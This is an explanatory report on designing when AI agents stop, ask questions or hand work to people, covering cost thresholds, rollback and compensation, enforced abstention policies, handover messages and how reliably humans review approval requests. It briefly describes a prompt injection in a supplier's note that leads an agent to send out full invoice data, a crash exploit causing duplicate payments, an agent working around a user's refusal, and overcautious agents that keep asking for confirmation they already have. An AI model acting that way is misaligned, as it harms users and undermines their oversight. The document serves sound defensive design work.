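| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
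| To request passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

These figures suggest that Claude Code tends to ask more often on harder tasks. They can't show whether it stopped at the right moments, because Anthropic had no record of when it should have stopped. On the users' side of the table, almost a third of interruptions supplied context or corrections, and in some of those cases the agent could presumably have asked first.

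Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may be unnecessary and that product features, such as a mode for planning before acting, may affect how often the agent asks. The data come from one company's product, used overwhelmingly for software, in late 2025 and early 2026, so they cover older models than most of those on the HiL-Bench leaderboard. Claude did the classifying, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's researchers from checking the underlying sessions by hand.

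The agent should abstain on half of the tasks in AgentAbstain, but probably on a much smaller share in ordinary work. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible.

Suppose an agent should stop on 20 of every 1,000 tasks. With Opus 4.7's original rates, it would stop correctly on about 16 of them and needlessly on about 184 of the other 980. With the added policy, it would stop correctly on about 19 and needlessly on about 399. The policy would therefore add about 77 needless stops for each additional correct one. By the cost rule, it is worthwhile only if a missed stop is at least 77 times as bad as an unnecessary question, which is plausible for a bank transfer but not for a change to a draft.

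## Designing the stop and the handover for an agent

Unlike a car, which comes to rest in one place, an agent can stop at the right moment and still leave work half done in a database, a bank account and several people's inboxes at once. An agent is in a safe stopped state if little gets worse while the work waits and somebody can still finish the job or undo it.

### When halting is the worst option

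Suppose an agent is moving a million customer records from an old database to a new one, at 10,000 records a minute. The website reads only the old database until the last record has moved, so customers whose records have been moved cannot log in. Partway through the move, a monitor raises an alarm. The agent could halt until somebody looks at the problem eight hours later, move the records back, or finish the job. The table shows the total minutes of access customers would lose for each option.

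| Records moved before the alarm | Halt for eight hours | Move them back | Finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 192 million | 8 million | 42 million |
| 900,000 | 432 million | 40.5 million | 9.5 million |

Halting partway through a migration is by far the worst choice, and somebody still has to finish or undo the migration. If x is the share of records already moved, the work of undoing is proportional to x² and the work of finishing to 1 − x². Finishing takes less work than undoing once the agent has moved more than about 71 per cent of them.

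This comparison assumes that the agent can still do the work correctly. If the alarm sounded because the agent was garbling dates of birth, halting might be best, because finishing would garble the rest and moving the records back would put the errors into the old database.

A different problem arises in a payment run if the connection to the bank drops while an agent is making the 61st of 100 payments. Halting does limited damage, since the remaining 39 suppliers get their money late, but nobody knows whether the 61st payment went through. If the agent retries it, the supplier may be paid twice, and if the agent moves on, the supplier may get nothing.

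### Checkpoints, staging and compensation

A *checkpoint* is a saved state that a system can return to. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both an agent's context (the text it is working from) and its working environment, and keeps information from the failed attempt. If only the environment were restored, the agent's context would still mention files it had created since the checkpoint, and the agent would try to use them after they were gone.

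Restoring a checkpoint resets only what the software controls, so it doesn't reverse a bank transfer. *ACRFence* (2026) describes how a dishonest payee could exploit this by making the agent crash just after a transfer. The software restores the last checkpoint, the model writes a new reference number for the same payment, and the bank accepts it as a new transaction. None of the 12 agent frameworks in the paper's survey guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once.

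Part of the solution is to have ordinary software, rather than the model, assign one reference number to each invoice. If the bank ignores repeat requests with the same number, the agent can safely retry the 61st payment. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a design in which the agent only proposes actions. A separate service rejects outdated proposals and releases the others through a queue that filters out duplicates.

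In a *staged commit*, the agent prepares its changes where they cannot affect anyone, then puts them into effect in one final step. For the migration, it would copy the records instead of moving them, compare the two databases, and only then switch the website over. It would also have to copy any records that changed in the meantime. The agent could halt at any point before the switch without locking anybody out.

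Some jobs cannot delay all their effects until a single final step. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains the *saga*, an idea from 1980s database research that divides a long job into small ones and gives each a *compensating action* that undoes its effects. If an agent has booked a flight and a hotel and then cannot find a hire car, the software cancels the hotel and then the flight.

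Compensation does not always restore the original state. *POLAR* (2026) gives the strict test from planning theory, in which an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the initial state. Sending an email fails this test once the client has read it, because the agent can send a correction but cannot make the client forget the first message. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of 435 works offered any rollback mechanism.

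The repair can also go wrong. *Robust Agent Compensation* warns that some systems rely on a language model to choose the compensating action and fill in its details, so the model that made the original error may also get the repair wrong. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds that undoing one agent's work may require coordinating with other agents that were acting at the same time. It proposes labelling every action in advance as fully, partly or not compensable, and requiring explicit authorisation for any action that is not compensable.

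An agent should therefore run its checks before irreversible steps. Checking an email address takes the same effort before or after the agent sends the message, but a check afterwards can't stop the message from going to the wrong person. Designers should also put irreversible steps as late in the job as possible, which would have helped the agents in AgentAbstain that cancelled a flight before looking for another seat. The last check should come immediately before the step, since a seat that was free ten minutes ago may have been taken.

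### Three gaps and three responses

*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues that benchmarks and product metrics reward agents for carrying on, because a lucky guess counts as a completed task while a justified question may not. Its Informed Abstention Framework blocks the agent's next tool call until the agent meets the conditions for it. The response depends on which kind of condition is unmet.

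| Gap | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Specification: a required detail is missing | The user wants to give Sarah a $500 bonus, and the company employs two Sarahs | Ask for that detail |
| Verification: the agent cannot confirm the state of the system | It has restarted a server but cannot tell whether the server is running | Make one limited check, then hand over if the answer is still unclear |
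| Authority: nobody has clearly approved this step | A user with standard permissions requests a $5,000 bonus | State the exact action and its effects, and hand the decision to a person |

Each tool has a written policy that specifies which actions need approval, so the model does not have to judge how sensitive its own action is. Software outside the model intercepts each tool call to enforce the policy. It looks for missing fields, checks the system's state up to five times at half-second intervals, and has a separate language model check whether the user has approved the action. This second model receives the conversation but not the agent's reasoning, the kind of input that misled one of Anthropic's monitors in the cybersecurity incidents.

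Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested the framework with seven models on 144 simulated scenarios in personnel work and server administration. In 120 hazardous scenarios, the agent was supposed to hold back. In the other 24, the user had authorised the task and supplied everything the agent needed. Each cell below gives the share of hazardous scenarios in which the agent held back, then the share of authorised tasks it completed without needless friction.

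| Model | Prompt: be efficient | Prompt: be careful | Enforcing software |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% / 79.2% | 83.3% / 4.2% | 90.0% / 91.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8% / 91.7% | 63.3% / 83.3% | 87.5% / 75.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% / 29.2% | 75.8% / 8.3% | 90.0% / 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% / 45.8% | 81.7% / 62.5% | 90.8% / 91.7% |

Across all seven models, enforcement blocked 87.5 to 91 per cent of hazardous actions and left 75 to 92 per cent of authorised tasks usable. The careful prompt alone made some agents almost useless, because they kept asking for confirmation they already had.

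However, part of the recovery in usability may come from a one-line instruction not to ask again once the user had confirmed an action, which the agents with enforcement had and the careful prompt lacked. The usability figures are also imprecise because they rest on 24 scenarios, which probably come from only four originals and their paraphrases.

It is unclear what happened in the hazardous scenarios that enforcement missed. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian attribute them to agents that declined on their own without calling a tool, which would mean no harm followed. But they write that such refusals satisfy their safety measure, so this explanation seems incomplete.

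The approach requires a policy for each tool, so it suits an agent with a few dozen tools. With hundreds, writing the policies is a large job and requires people with the authority to decide who may approve what.

### When a handover is worth its cost

A missing field is a clear reason to stop, but often an agent has everything it needs and may still fail. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, treats this as an optimal stopping problem, in which the agent decides after each step whether to go on or hand over. Let b be its current probability of success, L the cost of failure, γ the cost of a handover, and q the probability that whoever takes over succeeds. With one step left, going on costs (1 − b)L on average and handing over costs γ + (1 − q)L. The agent should therefore hand over when

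b < q − γ/L.

Suppose a failure costs 100, and a handover costs 5 and succeeds 98 per cent of the time. The threshold is 0.98 − 0.05 = 0.93. An agent with a 90 per cent chance of success should hand over, because going on costs 10 on average and the handover costs 5 + 2 = 7. (This is the cost rule for alarms, with an allowance for the chance that the handover fails too.)

If a failure costs only 4, the threshold is 0.98 − 1.25 = −0.27, so the agent should never hand over, because even certain failure would cost less than the handover. Whether the same piece of work can justify a handover may depend on its stage. A badly worded email might cost 100 once the agent has sent it to a client, but 4 while it is still a draft that somebody will read.

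An agent with more than one step left can gather evidence before deciding whether to go on or hand over. Suppose it has an 80 per cent chance of success, and the loss is 0 if it succeeds, 20 if it goes on and fails, and 7 if it hands over. Going on without checking gives an average loss of 0.2 × 20 = 4. A check that adds a loss of 1 and shows for certain whether the agent will succeed lowers the average to 1 + 0.2 × 7 = 2.4, so the agent should check first. There is no such reduction if the agent has already taken the irreversible step.

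In Shaikh's simulation of 40-step tasks, the best policy handed over 40 per cent of tasks and got 96.0 per cent right. A simpler rule that ignored the value of later evidence handed over 68 per cent and got 93.4 per cent right.

All this depends on a calibrated estimate of b. If an agent puts its chance of success at 95 per cent when it is actually 80, it continues at an expected loss of 20 instead of handing over at a loss of 7. Shaikh proves that, at the threshold above, the average extra loss is at most L times the average error in the estimate. Confident errors do the most harm. When Shaikh made 30 per cent of the simulated failures look like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2 to 85.7 per cent and the handover rate fell from 47 to 37 per cent.

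The value of q is easy to overestimate, because an agent hands over its hardest cases. In a test on 257 programming tasks, a small model solved 62 per cent and a larger one 81 per cent, but the larger model solved only 54 (56 per cent) of the 97 tasks that the small one had failed. Using 56 per cent for q would lower the threshold in the example from 0.93 to 0.51. Shaikh's agent hands over to a stronger model, and a person may fail on different tasks. A person also costs more and may not be available.

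### What to tell the person, and what to do if nobody replies

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian want a handover to explain what the agent attempted, which condition it could not meet, and what the person has to decide. For the interrupted payment run, a message might contain the following:

| Part of the message | Example |
|---|---|
| Original instruction | Pay September's approved invoices |
| Work so far | 60 invoices paid (list attached), 39 not started |
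| Reason for stopping | The connection dropped during a £480 payment to a printing firm, and the bank has not confirmed it |
| Decision needed | Check the bank statement, then choose "already paid" or "pay now" |
| If nobody answers by 16:00 | The agent pays the other 39 once the connection is back, and leaves this one unpaid |

The last row is easy to forget. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a common format for messages between people and agents that includes it as a standard field. An agent can send a short question, which CHAP calls a whisper, with a fixed set of answers, a deadline and a default. In one example, an agent asks the personnel department whether parental leave for adoption follows the same rules as for a birth. The possible answers are yes, no and "needs case by case". If nobody replies by 17:00, the agent uses the third,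 which commits the company to nothing.

CHAP provides the field, but each agent's designers have to choose the default. Silence should not count as approval for an irreversible action. Waiting is not always safe, as the migration shows. If moving the records back takes 40 minutes and customers start to log in at 8:00, an agent that asks for help at 7:00 can wait for an answer only until 7:20. The default also has to be safe when many agents use it at once, since a single outage could produce thousands of unanswered questions.

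The CHAP protocol records an agent's abstention separately from a timeout, so a company can later tell an agent that declined to decide from one that crashed. A rollback adds a correcting entry to the record and leaves the earlier entries in place. CHAP is still a draft, and Shahid and colleagues list trials in real workplaces as future work. They state that the protocol offers no defence against a person who approves something without reading it.

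Designers should plan how an agent handles a refusal as carefully as how it asks for permission. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes a user who refused several permission requests. The agent then tried another approach, and the user could not tell whether it still respected the limit they had tried to set. Users should therefore be able to refuse the goal as well as the particular command.

### How carefully people read approval requests

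Even an attentive person can approve a harmful action if the request leaves out the steps that led to it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead it to copy the full invoice data into a file, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name in the request all look fine.

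Their solution is a request that quotes the user's original restriction, shows the exact action, sums up its combined effect in one statement, and links to the evidence. They tested it on 80 volunteers, who each judged six safe and six unsafe requests:

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
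| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| The exact action, the original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it better probably helped too, but the margin of error includes no effect. Even with the best version, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

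Half of those requests were unsafe. Dangerous requests are rare in ordinary work, so people may read requests less carefully there. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who each worked through a coding session in which a clearly dangerous command replaced one routine permission prompt. Only 13.6 per cent rejected it. The share was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

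Such figures change the escalation rule, because a person who only approves or rejects an action helps only by rejecting bad ones. If the reviewer rejects a share r of them, asking is worthwhile when

b < 1 − γ/(rL).

With the values used earlier (L = 100, γ = 5), a perfect reviewer is worth asking whenever the action's chance of success is below 95 per cent. That threshold drops to 71 per cent for a reviewer who catches 17 per cent of bad actions, and to zero for one who catches 5 per cent, so asking that reviewer is never worthwhile.

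Evidence from everyday work also supports this, though less strongly. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, but most of those prompts are probably for harmless commands. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), and 64 per cent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed the agent's code, the figure was still 61 per cent. It was 70 per cent among developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents, compared with 43 per cent among those who did not.

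In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. Between their earliest and latest reviews, their approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 per cent and their comments per review fell by 22 per cent. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they had no measure of code quality, so the approval rate may have risen because the agents improved.

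### Stopping too often and too rarely

Frequent approval requests can teach people to approve without looking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had set the agent to run without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) concludes that an agent is safest when it asks about some actions but not all, because each request uses up part of a reviewer's attention.

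Anthropic's figures allow a rough check of that claim. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions in a session, and the user catches 17 per cent of harmful ones in the first 50 requests and 5 per cent after that. If the agent asks about every action, the user catches about 6 per cent of the harmful ones. If it asks about only 50, the user catches 17 per cent of the harmful ones among them. Asking about only 50 is safer if those 50 include more than about 36 per cent of the harmful actions.

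But an agent that rarely asks for approval can do harm that nobody sees, and people catch some of that harm when they are asked. In an experiment described in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who answered prompts as the agent worked approved 40 per cent of the actions that went beyond its task and stopped the rest. The share stopped was 25 percentage points lower with rules that participants wrote in advance.

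Anthropic recommends leaving most approvals to the classifier in Claude Code's automatic mode, which blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the study and did not get worse as sessions went on. The testers had caught only six of the 116 commands it missed, so also asking a person about every command would have added little. But Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run longer without interruption, and it does not report how often the classifier blocked safe commands in the study. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

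The two risks are easier to balance if the agent asks a person only in certain cases. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a filter that sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. It blocks dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones automatically and sends the rest to a person. Developers seem to want something similar. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 per cent wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57 per cent wanted it to check in when its instructions were ambiguous.

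People may also judge a whole plan more carefully than a single command. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes but only 3 per cent of its permission requests. They probably reject many of the plans over taste rather than danger, but the rate suggests that they read them. People also see a plan before any irreversible step, though approving it cannot cover problems that appear only after work begins.
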